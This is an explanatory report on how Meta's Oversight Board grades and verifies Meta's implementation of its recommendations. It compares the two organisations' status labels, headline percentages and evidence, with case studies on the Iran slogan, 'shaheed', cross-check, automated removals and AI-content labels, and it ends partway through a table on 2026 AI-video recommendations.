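# How the Oversight Board tracks Meta's implementation of its recommendations

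## How does the Oversight Board check whether Meta follows its recommendations?

The Oversight Board is a body of outside experts that reviews how Meta moderates posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the plan in 2018, and the Board picked its first cases in October 2020, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's December 2025 report on its first five years. The Board now has 20 members (Oversight Board, 2026). Users can appeal Meta's decisions to remove a post or leave it up. Meta can also refer cases to the Board or ask it for a policy advisory opinion, which is a review of a whole policy or programme.

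Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. It contributed $130 million in 2020 and $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Accounts of the next round differ. In the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), trust chair Stephen Neal described a $30 million contribution that would fund the Board through 2027, while Reuters reported a 2024 commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026, Meta committed enough to fund the Board through 2028. Board co-chair Carozza announced this in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* without giving the amount, which Reuters reported as $13 million.

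The Board's rulings on particular posts bind Meta. Facebook (2020) promised to carry out each ruling within seven days and to assess whether it could apply the ruling to identical posts in a parallel context. It is easy to see whether Meta has complied on the post itself, because the post is either on the platform or removed.

The Oversight Board's recommendations ask Meta to change a rule, how it enforces a rule, or what it tells the public. Meta must respond publicly to each one within 60 days but may decline it, according to *Oversight Board recommendations*, the company's running table of them. When Meta agrees, outsiders often cannot tell whether it has acted. They can read new wording in the public rules, but they cannot see new instructions to human reviewers or a retrained classifier (a system that predicts whether a post breaks a rule).

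### How the tracking began

In its first year, the Board recorded only whether Meta had agreed to each recommendation, according to *Burden of Proof*, a February 2024 paper by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues on the Board's own data team. The Board had no way to judge how far Meta had carried out a recommendation or whether Meta had understood it, and it had not decided what would count as proof. In July 2021 it created an Implementation Committee, made up of Board Members, and then hired a team to collect and analyse data for the committee.

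In a January 2021 decision about a claimed COVID-19 cure, the Board asked Meta to report on how it had enforced its Community Standards, the public rules for posts, during the pandemic. Meta replied that it would keep looking for ways to communicate how well its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation were working. That reply addressed only misinformation about the pandemic, but the Board had asked about enforcement of all the rules. A conversation later cleared this up. Shiffman and colleagues attribute the misunderstanding to the two sides communicating only in writing and to the recommendation itself, which combined several requests and set no benchmark for success.

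The Board therefore now leaves room to clarify its intent with Meta after a decision comes out, and it tries to ask for only one change per recommendation. It also includes a measure of implementation, which states what Meta must do or show before the Board will count the work as done. For a recommendation that moderators should see every image in a multi-image post before judging it, the measure is that Meta shares internal documents describing the change to the moderators' screen. Other measures set a numerical target. When Meta replaced CrowdTangle, its old tool for searching public posts, with the Meta Content Library, the Board asked it to give former CrowdTangle users access to the new tool within three weeks of applying. The measure required a complete list of those users and proof that at least 75% of the onboarding times were three weeks or less.

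A measure of implementation sets the standard before Meta replies, which makes it harder for either side to change the standard afterwards. However, Meta has not agreed to accept the Board's standard and keeps its own.

### Grading the answer

The Board first grades Meta's response to each recommendation on three criteria: whether Meta has acknowledged and addressed every part of the recommendation, given a concrete timeline, and committed to concrete action. A response that meets all three is "Comprehensive", one that meets two is "Somewhat Comprehensive", and anything less is "Not Comprehensive". The Board grades again each time Meta posts an update and counts everything Meta has said so far, so Meta can raise a poor grade by supplying what was missing.

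When Meta's initial responses fall short, they usually lack a timeline. As of 11 December 2023, when the Board had issued 242 recommendations, 53% of initial responses had received the middle grade for this reason. Shiffman and colleagues are fairly forgiving about this because a single recommendation can affect several teams and products, and Meta tends to supply dates later, once those teams have settled their plans.

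The Board grades how fully Meta responds to each recommendation and uses a separate label for what Meta then does. Meta can therefore get a good grade without doing what the Board asked. In a case about a Nazi quote, the Board asked for a public list of the organisations and individuals that Meta designates as dangerous. Meta declined after studying the idea, but a table from the Oversight Board rates the response "Comprehensive".

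### The seven implementation statuses

The Oversight Board gives each recommendation one of seven implementation statuses, which it lists in *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*. The definitions below paraphrase those of Shiffman and colleagues, and the fourth label is shortened.

| Implementation status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Implementation demonstrated through published information | Meta has published information or data that lets the Board confirm the work is complete. |
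| Partial implementation demonstrated through published information | Meta has carried out a central part and given the Board enough data to verify it, but may have missed something important or done it slightly differently than the Board intended. |
| Progress reported | Meta has committed to the change but has published nothing that lets the Board confirm progress or completion. |
| Meta reported implementation or described as work Meta already does, without published proof | Meta says the work is done, or that it was doing it already, and has given no evidence. |
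| Recommendation declined after feasibility assessment | Meta studied the idea, decided against it and gave some context for the decision. |
| Recommendation omitted, declined or reframed | Meta did not respond, refused, or recast the recommendation so heavily that its work would no longer carry it out. |
| Awaiting first response | Meta has not yet replied. |

Only the first two categories count as verified implementation, one full and the other partial. The fourth matters most to the method because the Board uses it when it has only Meta's word that a recommendation was implemented. This leaves the burden of proof with Meta. If Meta produces the evidence later, even two years late, the recommendation moves to a higher category.

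The word "published" in a status does not always mean that the public can repeat the Board's check, because some measures of implementation require Meta only to show documents to the Board. The labels have also changed slightly. By 18 August 2025 the Board was counting "declined" separately from "omitted or reframed", so anyone comparing its totals across years has to add the two back together.

### Meta's own labels

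Meta uses a separate system that labels both its commitment to each recommendation and the status of the work. There are five commitment levels. "Implementing in full" means that Meta agrees and has done or will do what the Board asked. "Implementing in part" means that it agrees with the overall aim and has done or will do related work. "Assessing feasibility" means that it is still deciding. "Work Meta already does" means that it considers its existing practices enough to meet the request. "No further action" means that it refuses the recommendation.

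The status is then "complete", "in progress" or "no further updates". "No further updates" covers both refusals and work Meta already does. In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta also lists some recommendations under a fourth heading, "long term".

"Complete" is the label most likely to mislead. Meta defines it as full or partial implementation in line with its own response to the Board, a definition it was already using in November 2021 (Meta, 2021). Meta therefore measures completion against what it said it would do, which may be much less than the Board asked for. After Meta suspended Donald Trump's account, for example, the Board asked it to publish the number of profile, page and account restrictions by region and country. Meta now reports such figures for European Union member states, as EU law requires. In the appendix, it lists the recommendation as both "implementing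 in part" and "complete", which is consistent with its definitions.

Meta's headline figure in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) is 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by 31 December 2025, but this includes both recommendations it has committed to implement and those whose feasibility it has committed to explore.

Meta and the Board both publish their labels. The Board's online Recommendation Tracker lists each recommendation, Meta's successive responses and the Board's assessment. Meta publishes a table, last updated on 5 June 2026, and a periodic report whose appendix gives each recommendation's previous and current commitment levels, its status and a short account of the work. The reports used to be quarterly, but Meta announced in its report for the last quarter of 2023 that it and the Board had decided to move to two a year. Meta says the change gives its staff more time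 for the work itself, matches its teams' half-year planning and should reduce repetitive entries. It also means a longer wait for updates. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta's fifteenth report, came out on 19 March and covers events only up to the end of December.

### What the Board asks for, and what it gets

The Board and Meta negotiate over the evidence for each status. Implementation data, such as an internal policy document or screenshots of the notice that users now receive, show whether Meta made the change it said it would make. Impact data show how the change affected content, errors or users. For example, after recommending that Meta always tell people which rule they had broken, the Board asked how often users broke the rules again before and after the change. For its recommendation that Meta restore human review of appeals to pre-pandemic levels, the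 Board wanted to know the share of eligible appeals that a person had reviewed.

The Board has also asked for the test sets of particular classifiers, with the correct label for each post, the system's output and the threshold at which the system acts. With this data, the Board could work out for itself how often a classifier is wrong and what would happen if Meta moved the threshold.

Meta often does not provide such data, sometimes for privacy reasons. The Board wanted the complete list of former CrowdTangle users as proof that researchers had moved to the new tool, but Meta never supplied it, saying that sharing it would go against its privacy programme. In other cases the data does not exist. In the Wampum Belt case, about a post of indigenous art that Meta had wrongly removed as hate speech, the Board asked how accurately moderators apply the exceptions for artistic expression and for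 discussion of human rights abuses. Meta had no ready sample of such posts, and specialists would have had to label one by hand. Thirteen months after the recommendation, Meta supplied an accuracy figure for hate speech enforcement as a whole, which, as Shiffman and colleagues point out, does not show how accurately moderators handle the posts the Board was worried about.

Data retention rules also make checking harder. Meta improved its detection of breast cancer awareness posts in July 2021, but when it measured the effect in 2023, it had not kept the data needed to add up two years of results. It could provide only a 30-day count, with no total to compare it with.

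Meta can disclose a lot of data without answering the Board's question. In a case about protests in support of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the Board recommended that Meta tell users when a single insulting phrase was the problem, so that they could repost without it. It later asked how much content users had preserved this way. Meta replied that between 10 July and 1 October 2023 it had sent users warnings about more than 100 million pieces of content, and that users chose to delete their posts in more than 20% of cases. This was more than Meta had shared before, and it covered twelve weeks rather than the 30 days covered by earlier figures. But Meta did not report how many of those users then posted a revised version.

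Public data fill only some of the gaps. Meta's regular enforcement reports are too coarse to isolate the effect of one recommendation. CrowdTangle covered only public pages, groups and accounts, while most of the Board's cases begin with an ordinary user's post. Meta's page of impact assessments, last updated on 30 October 2025, lists twelve cases. Meta notes there that most such assessments draw on its internal data. The Board did the counting itself in two of the twelve cases.

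### The Iran slogan test

In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei" but which protesters commonly use to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta removed the post as a threat. In January 2023 the Board overturned the removal and recommended that Meta tell its reviewers to allow the slogan in the context of the protests, and that it reverse the penalties it had wrongly imposed on users. To show that it had done this, Meta was to report how much content it had restored and how many accounts were affected. Meta said it had done the work but did not provide these figures.

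So the Board looked for the restored posts in public data. In October 2022, the research consultancy Memetica had used CrowdTangle to collect public posts from 17 July to 17 October that contained the slogan. After Meta reported the change, the Board's data team repeated the search for the same three months, so posts from later protests could not raise the count. (The paper dates the second search to May 2022, but the posts did not exist then, so May 2023 seems more likely.) A post that appeared only in the second search had presumably been down during the first and was later restored.

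The team first dropped every group, page or account that was in Memetica's collection but not its own, because it could not tell whether Meta or the user had taken those posts down. It then ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for each platform. This test pairs the earlier and later counts for each account, ranks the changes by size, and is used to check whether the rises outweigh the falls by more than chance would explain.

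| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the first collection | 504 | 94 |
| Posts left after dropping missing accounts | 482 | 84 |
| Posts in the second collection | 488 | 102 |
| Posts found only in the second collection | 20 | 18 |
| Probability of so large a difference by chance (p) | 0.93 | 0.002 |

The team found no significant change on Facebook, where most of the 20 reappearing posts came from a single anti-Khamenei group. On Instagram it found a significant increase, which Shiffman and colleagues put at nearly 30% and the Board's five-year report puts at 29%. However, the counts in the paper's appendix show an increase of only 21%, from 84 posts to 102.

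The filter drops accounts that had disappeared, which removes losses from the comparison while still counting every post that appeared as a gain. With the dropped posts put back, Instagram rises from 94 to 102, or 9%, and Facebook falls from 504 to 488. The team had a fair reason for the filter and says it cannot confidently attribute the whole increase to restored posts, but the filter still pushes the result in the direction the Board hoped for. The test is decent evidence that some Instagram posts came back. It doesn't cover private accounts or show whether Meta lifted the penalties, as half of the recommendation asked.

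The Board ran the test because Meta had supplied no evidence. Meta later cited the result as its evidence in *Empowering Political Speech During Protests*, a February 2025 page on the impact of this recommendation.

### The "shaheed" test

The second count concerns the Arabic word "shaheed", which is often translated as "martyr" but has several meanings. Meta used to remove posts that applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it presumed the word was praise. In February 2023, Meta asked the Board for a policy advisory opinion on this, and the Board advised it to remove such posts only when they carried signals of violence or broke some other rule. Meta changed the policy. *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) mentions that Meta had also given the Board access to the Meta Content Library by then.

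The Board's data team used the library to collect 31,498 posts from before and after the change, covering March to August 2024 and October 2024 to April 2025. In the later period, it found 19.5% more posts per day that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. If the collection covers every day of both periods, the daily count rose from about 72 posts to about 86.

This design is weaker than the one in the Iran case because the team compared two different periods instead of searching the same three months twice. Anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the count. The Board had linked the old rule to censorship of people commenting on the violence in Gaza and Sudan, and the number of people writing about the dead would vary with the fighting. A change in how Meta ranks posts could also have pushed more of them past 50,000 views, even if people wrote no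 more than before. The count also covers every use of the word, including the many that the old rule never affected.

Meta's enforcement also changed in the middle of the later period. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the company announced it would stop proactively scanning for less severe violations and focus its automated systems on content such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. This may matter less for "shaheed", because the rule on that word belonged to the policy on dangerous organisations, which covers terrorism, but the two averages can't rule out an effect. The Board could have compared "shaheed" with a word common in the same conversations that Meta had never restricted. If use of that word had also risen by a fifth, the change to the "shaheed" rule would explain little of the increase. The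 Board's annual report includes neither this comparison nor a significance test like the one the Board ran for the Iranian slogan.

Meta is much better placed to answer the question. It told the Board that "shaheed" accounted for more removals under its Community Standards than any other word, so it must have counted those removals at least once. Monthly counts of those removals from before and after the change would be stronger evidence than any tally of the posts that stayed up.

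## What share of the recommendations has Meta implemented?

On 18 August 2025, the Oversight Board counted 34% of its recommendations as implemented, 19% fully and 15% partially, with evidence from published information or data. These figures come from the latest full table, which is in the Board's 2024 annual report. The Board reposted the report in July 2026 with the table unchanged.

The counts and changes below are those of the Oversight Board. The percentages divide each count by 315, the sum of the rows.

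| Implementation status, 18 August 2025 | Recommendations | Share of 315 | Change since the 2023 annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full implementation, verified | 60 | 19% | +15 |
| Partial implementation, verified | 47 | 15% | +17 |
| Progress reported | 89 | 28% | +8 |
| Reported by Meta, or work it already does, without proof | 47 | 15% | +5 |
| Declined after feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% | −3 |
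| Declined | 34 | 11% | +2 |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% | +10 |

The 34% figure somewhat understates Meta's record because the denominator includes 89 recommendations it is still working on. The other 226 are closed, meaning Meta has either finished work on them or declined to act. The Board has verified full or partial implementation of 47% of these, and full implementation of 27%. Meta declined, omitted or reframed 32%.

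Meta says it has implemented or was already following the remaining 47 recommendations, 21% of the closed ones, but it has not given the Board proof. The share of closed recommendations that Meta follows at least in part is therefore between 47%, if none of these claims are true, and 68%, if all of them are.

Leaving out unfinished work also distorts the share, because refusals tend to enter the closed group sooner. Meta can refuse a recommendation within 60 days, but a change to its products can take years. In January 2021, the Board first recommended that Meta align the rules of Facebook and Instagram, and Shiffman and colleagues reported three years later that Meta had not done so. The 2024 annual report lists unified rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads among the changes Meta made in 2024 and early 2025.

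### Why the headline figures are so much higher

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), both published on 27 August 2025, each gave a headline figure more than twice as high as 34%. Both organisations have since published new figures, but in September 2026 the home page of the Oversight Board (2024) still showed an older one.

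| Headline figure | Source and date | Out of | What it adds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Oversight Board home page, still up in September 2026 | "250+" | Implemented or in progress |
| 74% | Oversight Board, August 2025 | 317 | Implemented, in progress, or work Meta reports it already does |
| 75% | Oversight Board, December 2025 | More than 300 | "Implemented", with no categories given |
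| 81% | Meta, August 2025 | 309 | Recommendations Meta has committed to implement or whose feasibility it has committed to explore |
| 80% | Meta, 31 December 2025 | 326 | The same as for the 81% |

The 74% does not match the Board's own table. The table's four favourable rows, which range from full implementation to Meta's unproved reports, add up to 243 recommendations. That is 77% of 317, or of the 315 recommendations in all the table's rows, whereas 74% of 317 would be about 235. The annual report does not explain either discrepancy. What the figure includes matters more than the mismatch, because the Board had verified full or partial implementation of only 107 of the 243 recommendations, or 44%.

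The Board's statement in its five-year report that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its recommendations is a bigger problem. Less than four months earlier, the Board's table showed 107 recommendations verified as implemented in full or in part. Adding the 47 that Meta said it had implemented but hadn't proved brings the total to 154, or 49% of 315. To reach 75%, Meta would have had to finish about 80 more by December, but the number verified had grown by only 32 between the Board's last two annual reports. The 75% almost certainly includes work in progress, as the 74% did, and the Board seems to have made the description inaccurate by shortening it.

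The Board is more careful elsewhere in the same report. It had recommended that Meta create a framework for judging its own efforts to protect elections, and in June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had done so. The Board welcomed this but said it had not yet seen the framework in use and could not assess whether it worked.

The 60% on the home page is out of date, but it may be the strictest of the five figures. Subtracting the changes in the August 2025 table from its totals gives the counts in the previous annual report. Of the 261 recommendations at that point, 156 (60%) were verified as fully or partly implemented, or were in progress. If the Board calculated the figure this way, it did not credit Meta for recommendations that the company said, without proof, it had implemented or was already following. The same calculation for August 2025 gives 62% of 315 recommendations.

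Meta's figures count the recommendations it has promised to carry out or study. They don't show how much of the work is finished, or whether a recommendation still counts after Meta has studied it and refused, as it had with 12 recommendations by August 2025. The appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 sorts 89 recommendations by status: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term and two with no further updates. The 66 in progress or long term would be about a fifth of the 326 in Meta's headline figure.

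The Board's 74% and Meta's 80% are close, but they measure different things. The Board's figure includes work that Meta says it already does, which Meta's wording leaves out, while Meta's figure includes ideas that it has only agreed to study. The totals also differ. In 2023 Meta counted 243 recommendations and the Board 242, a difference that Shiffman and colleagues attribute to the Board not having numbered its earliest ones.

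### Has the share risen?

The Board's older counts show slow progress. The table compares its latest figures with those that Shiffman and colleagues published for December 2023 and those in the 2023 annual report, again worked out by subtraction. The figures in the first two columns are no longer current.

| | 11 December 2023 | 2023 annual report | 18 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommendations counted | 242 | 261 | 315 |
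| Full implementation verified | 17% | 17% | 19% |
| Full or partial implementation verified | 27% | 29% | 34% |
| All four favourable statuses | 79% | 76% | 77% |
| Full or partial implementation verified, closed recommendations only | 41% of about 160 | 42% of 180 | 47% of 226 |

The share of recommendations with any favourable status has barely changed, while the share with verified full or partial implementation has risen by seven percentage points. The Board's headline figure counts every favourable status, so it does not change when a recommendation moves from "progress reported" to "implemented".

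The proportion of Meta's implementation claims backed by proof has also increased. In December 2023, Shiffman and colleagues noted that verified recommendations only slightly outnumbered those that Meta said, without proof, it had implemented or already followed (27% versus 19% of all recommendations). By August 2025, 107 recommendations had been verified in full or in part and 47 remained without proof, a ratio of more than two to one.

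Some of this growth may reflect better evidence rather than more work by Meta. The Board says that in 2024 it received its most detailed data yet on how its recommendations affected users. The verified share also tends to rise as recommendations get older, because Meta has had longer to act on them. Partial implementation rose by 17, compared with 15 for full implementation.

The number of recommendations that Meta omitted or reframed rose from 16 to 26, the fastest growth of any row. In the annual report's foreword, the Board's co-chairs write that in every quarter of 2024, Meta accepted and implemented many more recommendations than it turned down. The table has no quarterly figures, but the overall changes are consistent with this, since verified implementation, full or partial, grew by 32 and the three unfavourable rows together grew by nine.

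The number of recommendations that Meta declined after a feasibility assessment fell by three, so at least three must have moved to another status. The annual report does not identify them, but the drop suggests that Meta's refusals are not always final.

By Meta's own measure, the share has fallen. In February 2021, Facebook (2021) responded to the first 17 recommendations by committing to action on 11, saying it would assess the feasibility of five, and refusing one, which it said would have softened its enforcement against COVID-19 misinformation. The formula Meta uses today would put the share at 94%, though of only 17 recommendations. By August 2025, it was 81% of 309.

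The overall share has probably stayed near 80% in 2026. Meta's running table shows 21 responses between 13 January and 5 June. Meta said it would implement four recommendations in full and nine in part, and would assess the feasibility of three. It described four as work it already does and refused one. The 80% estimate adds these 21 to the 326 and assumes that Meta has not changed its earlier answers. Meta had not marked any of the 21 as complete by 5 June.

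### What the count leaves out

Each recommendation counts equally toward the share implemented, however many people it affects. Early in 2025, following a Board recommendation, Meta began letting users avoid a strike for a first, less serious violation by completing an educational exercise. A strike is a mark against an account that can lead to restrictions. Nearly 3 million people started the exercise within three months, and Meta reports that it removed more than 2 million strikes. Another recommendation led to an exception for posts that show non-consensual sexual touching, without nudity, to raise awareness of abuse. Just over 15,000 posts met the new criteria in the three months from December 2024, though the change may matter a great deal to the people who made them.

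The count can also include much the same request several times. The Board has asked Meta in more than one case to align the rules of Facebook and Instagram. Its five-year report cites seven decisions and opinions on the need to tell users which rule they have broken. A single change or refusal by Meta could therefore affect the status of several recommendations.

The Board defends its figures by saying that its method requires Meta to prove it has done the work. This means the Board doesn't simply take Meta's word for it, which makes the 34% more trustworthy than Meta's 80%. But the requirement doesn't solve the problems of weight or repetition, and it doesn't apply to the Board's headline figure, since 136 of the 243 recommendations in the four favourable rows are unfinished or unproved.

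Requiring proof also favours changes that are easy to prove, such as new wording in Meta's public rules. A small edit can count as full implementation while a large improvement to Meta's systems remains unverified. The verified share is therefore best read as a minimum for the share of recommendations Meta has carried out at least in part, and as a poor guide to how much has changed for users.

The Board also argues that even a refused recommendation can be useful, because it may draw attention to a problem or bring out information about Meta's practices, and so prompt a remedy later. This is plausible but difficult to test, since nobody knows what Meta would have done without the recommendation. The argument is stronger where the Board's review itself revealed new facts, as its review of cross-check did.

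### The cross-check recommendations

A count of implemented recommendations does not include disclosures such as those about Meta's cross-check programme, which gives extra review to viral posts and posts from influential accounts before Meta removes them. A whistleblower revealed the programme, and Meta later asked the Board for a policy advisory opinion on it. According to the five-year report, the Board's review made public for the first time how the programme worked, and Meta admitted that "a lack of governance" had allowed some users to escape enforcement.

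The opinion contained 32 recommendations, about a tenth of all the Board had issued by August 2025, so Meta's handling of this one programme can shift the overall share implemented by as much as ten percentage points.

Of the first ten numbered recommendations, Meta committed to implement one in full and seven in part, and refused two. It fully accepted the recommendation to bring more language and regional expertise into reviews. It refused to let users apply for the extra protection, arguing that people would try to game the process. It also refused to require listed users to promise explicitly to follow the rules, because this would reveal who was on the list.

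The seven partial commitments vary a good deal. The Board asked for clear public criteria for joining the lists, and Meta agreed to describe the categories in more detail but not to publish all the specific criteria. The Board also asked Meta to keep business considerations out of decisions on posts of public interest. Meta replied that such considerations would always be inherent to its operations, and offered to refine its existing safeguards.

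In its ninth recommendation, the Board asked for more than one employee, from different teams, to take part in the final step of adding anyone to a list. Meta said involving more staff would cost too much and proposed regular audits and quality checks instead. It labelled this "implementing in part" because it agreed with the goal. Going by the wording of Meta's headline, a response like this counts towards the 80% even though Meta rejected the specific change the Board requested.

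Meta has nevertheless reported a large reduction in delays in reviewing posts by prominent users, one of the Board's main concerns. Because of backlogs, these posts could stay up for weeks or even months before Meta reviewed and removed them. Meta told the Board that, for 90% of the review tasks created in the first half of 2023, resolution time was 96% shorter than in the second half of 2022.

The Board's report gives no waiting times, so readers cannot tell whether harmful posts now stay up for hours or for days. The figure also leaves out a tenth of the tasks, and if those were the slowest, they would include the delays that worried the Board most. The Board also cannot take all the credit, because Meta wrote in its response to the recommendations that it had already spent the past year speeding up decisions and reducing the risk of backlogs.

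In March 2025, the teams that run cross-check asked the Board how to extend it to more users. Turner (2025) writes in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the Board's advice led to more investment in Dynamic-Multi Review, which Meta uses to reduce wrongful removals at scale. Meta treats this work as part of implementing the original opinion, so the new advice did not add to the number of recommendations.

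## How far has Meta carried out the recommendations on automation and transparency?

Neither the Oversight Board nor Meta publishes an implementation rate for recommendations on automation or transparency. The Board sorts its recommendations into three types: content policy (the wording of the rules), enforcement (how Meta applies them) and transparency (what Meta tells the public). Automation falls under enforcement, together with human review and notices to users. The Board's tracker does not give rates by type.

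The closest available breakdown, by Shiffman and colleagues, covers recommendations with verified full or partial implementation and those still in progress. The counts below are estimates based on their rounded percentages of 242 recommendations.

| Type, 11 December 2023 | Share of verified (full or partial) | Approximate count | Share of those in progress | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
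| Content policy | 51% | 33 | 28% | 22 |
| Enforcement | 29% | 19 | 47% | 38 |
| Transparency | 20% | 13 | 25% | 20 |
| All types | 100% | 65 | 100% | 80 |

Content policy recommendations made up 51% of those verified. The breakdown doesn't show what share of content policy recommendations Meta implemented, because it leaves out how many of each type the Board had issued. Transparency recommendations made up the smallest share of those verified, yet Shiffman and colleagues write that transparency and content policy recommendations most often meet the Board's standard of proof. Both can be true if the Board issued few transparency recommendations.

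Enforcement recommendations were the slowest, with about two in progress for every one verified. Changes to Meta's systems take longer, and the Board needs internal data to check them. Content policy and transparency recommendations usually produce something public that the Board can read, such as the page Meta published when the Board asked it to explain how it enforces its lists of banned slurs.

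Meta also sorts recommendations by type in the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025.

| Type, second half of 2025 | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 16 |

Half of the transparency recommendations were complete, compared with 23% of the enforcement ones and 14% of the policy ones. These percentages cover only recommendations on which Meta gave an update for that half-year, so they aren't overall implementation rates. They exclude policy changes that Meta finished earlier, and several of the 34 in progress are waiting for the same rewrite of its rules on dangerous organisations. Meta also applies a weaker test of completion than the Board does. It listed all eight completed transparency recommendations, and six of the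 seven completed enforcement ones, as implemented only "in part".

### Breast cancer posts and automated removals

In October 2020, an automated system removed an Instagram post from Brazil meant to teach people the signs of breast cancer. The Board overturned the removal and asked Meta to get better at detecting text laid over images, so that its systems would stop flagging such posts. It also asked Meta to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals, and to publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that human reviewers later reversed.

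Meta has made the most progress on detection. As of 24 January 2023, the Oversight Board had only Meta's statement that it had improved the system. Meta later reported that, over 30 days in 2023, the improvements sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers that the system would otherwise have removed automatically. A new classifier for health content sent another 1,000 over about the same length of time. In a later, undated table, the Oversight Board lists full implementation as verified.

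Meta gave no total to compare these figures with. Shiffman and colleagues report that the Board had asked how many breast cancer posts Meta removed over a set period, and had offered to accept a figure for Brazil or for posts in Portuguese. The changes fixed most of the problem if Meta's systems had been wrongly removing 4,000 such posts a month, but made almost no difference if they had been removing 400,000. The figures also don't show how many of the 3,500 posts stayed up, since a human reviewer can also remove a post.

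The Board had suggested that Meta could instead report the nudity classifier's precision, which is the share of flagged posts that break the rule. That would have shown how often the system was still wrong. The Board has since taken up another case on breast cancer awareness posts, and it says in its five-year report that it continues to press Meta to improve in this area.

The other two requests apply well beyond breast cancer, and Meta has done less to meet them. It committed to the audits in full and made them part of its work on detection, but the Board has received no proof that they take place. The request for removal data was marked "progress reported" in January 2023 and still was in the later table. With those data, anyone could calculate an error rate for automated removals under each rule, though only a minimum one, because people review only some of the removals.

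### Banks of matched images

Meta keeps banks of images and videos that human reviewers have judged to break its rules, and its systems automatically remove new copies. One reviewer's mistake can therefore take down thousands of posts or more. In 2022 the Board ruled on such a mistake, involving a cartoon of police violence in Colombia. It asked Meta to reassess banked images when users often win appeals against their removal, and to limit how long a wrongly banked image stays in the bank. The Board would consider the time limit implemented once Meta had disclosed its target and then provided a year of data on its progress towards meeting it.

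In the second half of 2025, Meta gave the Board a confidential document on its "spike detection" system. When a banked image matches many posts, the system pauses removals so that staff can review the image. If they find that it breaks no rule, they delete it from the bank. If they miss their deadline, the system permanently stops removing copies. This is a sensible default because a slow review doesn't prolong mistaken removals.

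Meta marked the recommendation "complete" but implemented only part of it. Its update does not mention the year of data. The system also reacts to the number of matches, whereas the Board wanted successful appeals to prompt a reassessment. A wrongly banked image that few people post might never trigger it.

In 2025 the Board asked for a similar alarm for symbols that Meta links to dangerous organisations. A system can remove many innocent posts that contain such a symbol. At the end of the year Meta was still assessing whether this alarm was feasible and said it would keep using the existing system.

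### Classifier thresholds and training data

Meta sets the thresholds at which a classifier leaves a post alone, sends it to a person for review or removes it. A lower threshold for removal removes more violating posts but also more innocent ones. In its policy advisory opinion on the word "shaheed", the Board asked Meta to explain these thresholds in its Transparency Center, the website where Meta publishes its rules and reports.

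Meta has published general information about how its enforcement technology works, but the Oversight Board says in its five-year report that the company has not fully met the Board's recommendations in this area. The public would learn fairly little from a classifier's threshold without also knowing how often the classifier is wrong at that threshold. The removal data from the breast cancer case would help to show that error rate.

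Meta has been more willing to check its classifiers' training data. After a case about a video of a captive in Sudan, the Board asked Meta to audit whether the training data for a video classifier included enough languages, dialects and conflicts. This is the only completed enforcement recommendation in the 2025 appendix that Meta describes as implemented in full. Meta says it reviewed the data, found broad coverage and worked to fill gaps. The Board's measure of implementation requires detailed results, and Meta promised to share further insights confidentially. In April 2026, Meta also agreed in full to audit the training data for its hateful conduct policy for hateful uses of emojis.

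Meta has been changing how much it relies on automation. In the 2025 appendix, it describes a company-wide shift from automated detection to user reports. In a 2026 recommendation, the Board refers to Meta's announcement that it is deploying advanced AI systems for enforcement, and asks Meta to use them to find privacy violations too. Meta agreed in part on 7 August 2026. An error rate measured under one approach may be a poor guide to the error rate under the other, so publishing error rates regularly is more useful than a single audit.

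### Labels on AI-generated content

The Board recommended labels for AI-generated content in several cases, including one about an altered video of President Biden. Meta responded by adding "AI info" labels to a range of images, audio and video. Over 29 days in October 2024, users viewed more than 360 million labelled pieces of content on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram, according to the Board's five-year report. Users clicked on the labels of 6 million posts on Facebook (about 1.7% of the labelled content viewed there) and 13 million on Instagram (about 3.9%).

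Meta has adopted labels on a large scale. A label can inform people who never click on it, so the low click rates don't prove that the labels fail. But the figures leave out unlabeled AI-generated posts, which are the most likely to deceive people. They also don't separate harmless images from harmful fakes.

Meta applies a "High Risk" label to the more dangerous fakes in connection with critical events. In 2025, after a case about an alleged recording of a plan to rig elections in Iraqi Kurdistan, the Board asked Meta to put this label on every copy of the manipulated audio. Meta agreed in part and has marked the work complete. It also agreed in part to show labels in each user's chosen language, and that work is still in progress.

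### The 2026 rulings on AI video and deepfakes

The Board returned to the subject on 10 March 2026, according to its *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. The case concerned a fake video of damaged buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa, posted by a user in the Philippines who was posing as a news source. According to TechSpot, several people reported the video, but neither Meta nor its outside fact-checkers reviewed it.

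In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the Oversight Board asked for better detection, better labels and a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. It also wanted users to see details of a file's origin, based on common technical standards such as Content Credentials, which records the history of an image or recording. Meta answered the seven recommendations on 8 May.

| What the Board asked for | Meta's commitment level | Meta's status, 7 August 2026 |
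|---|---|---|
| Stronger tools for detecting AI-generated images, audio and video | Implementing in part | Complete |
| Content Credentials that users can see whenever the details exist | Implementing in part | In progress |
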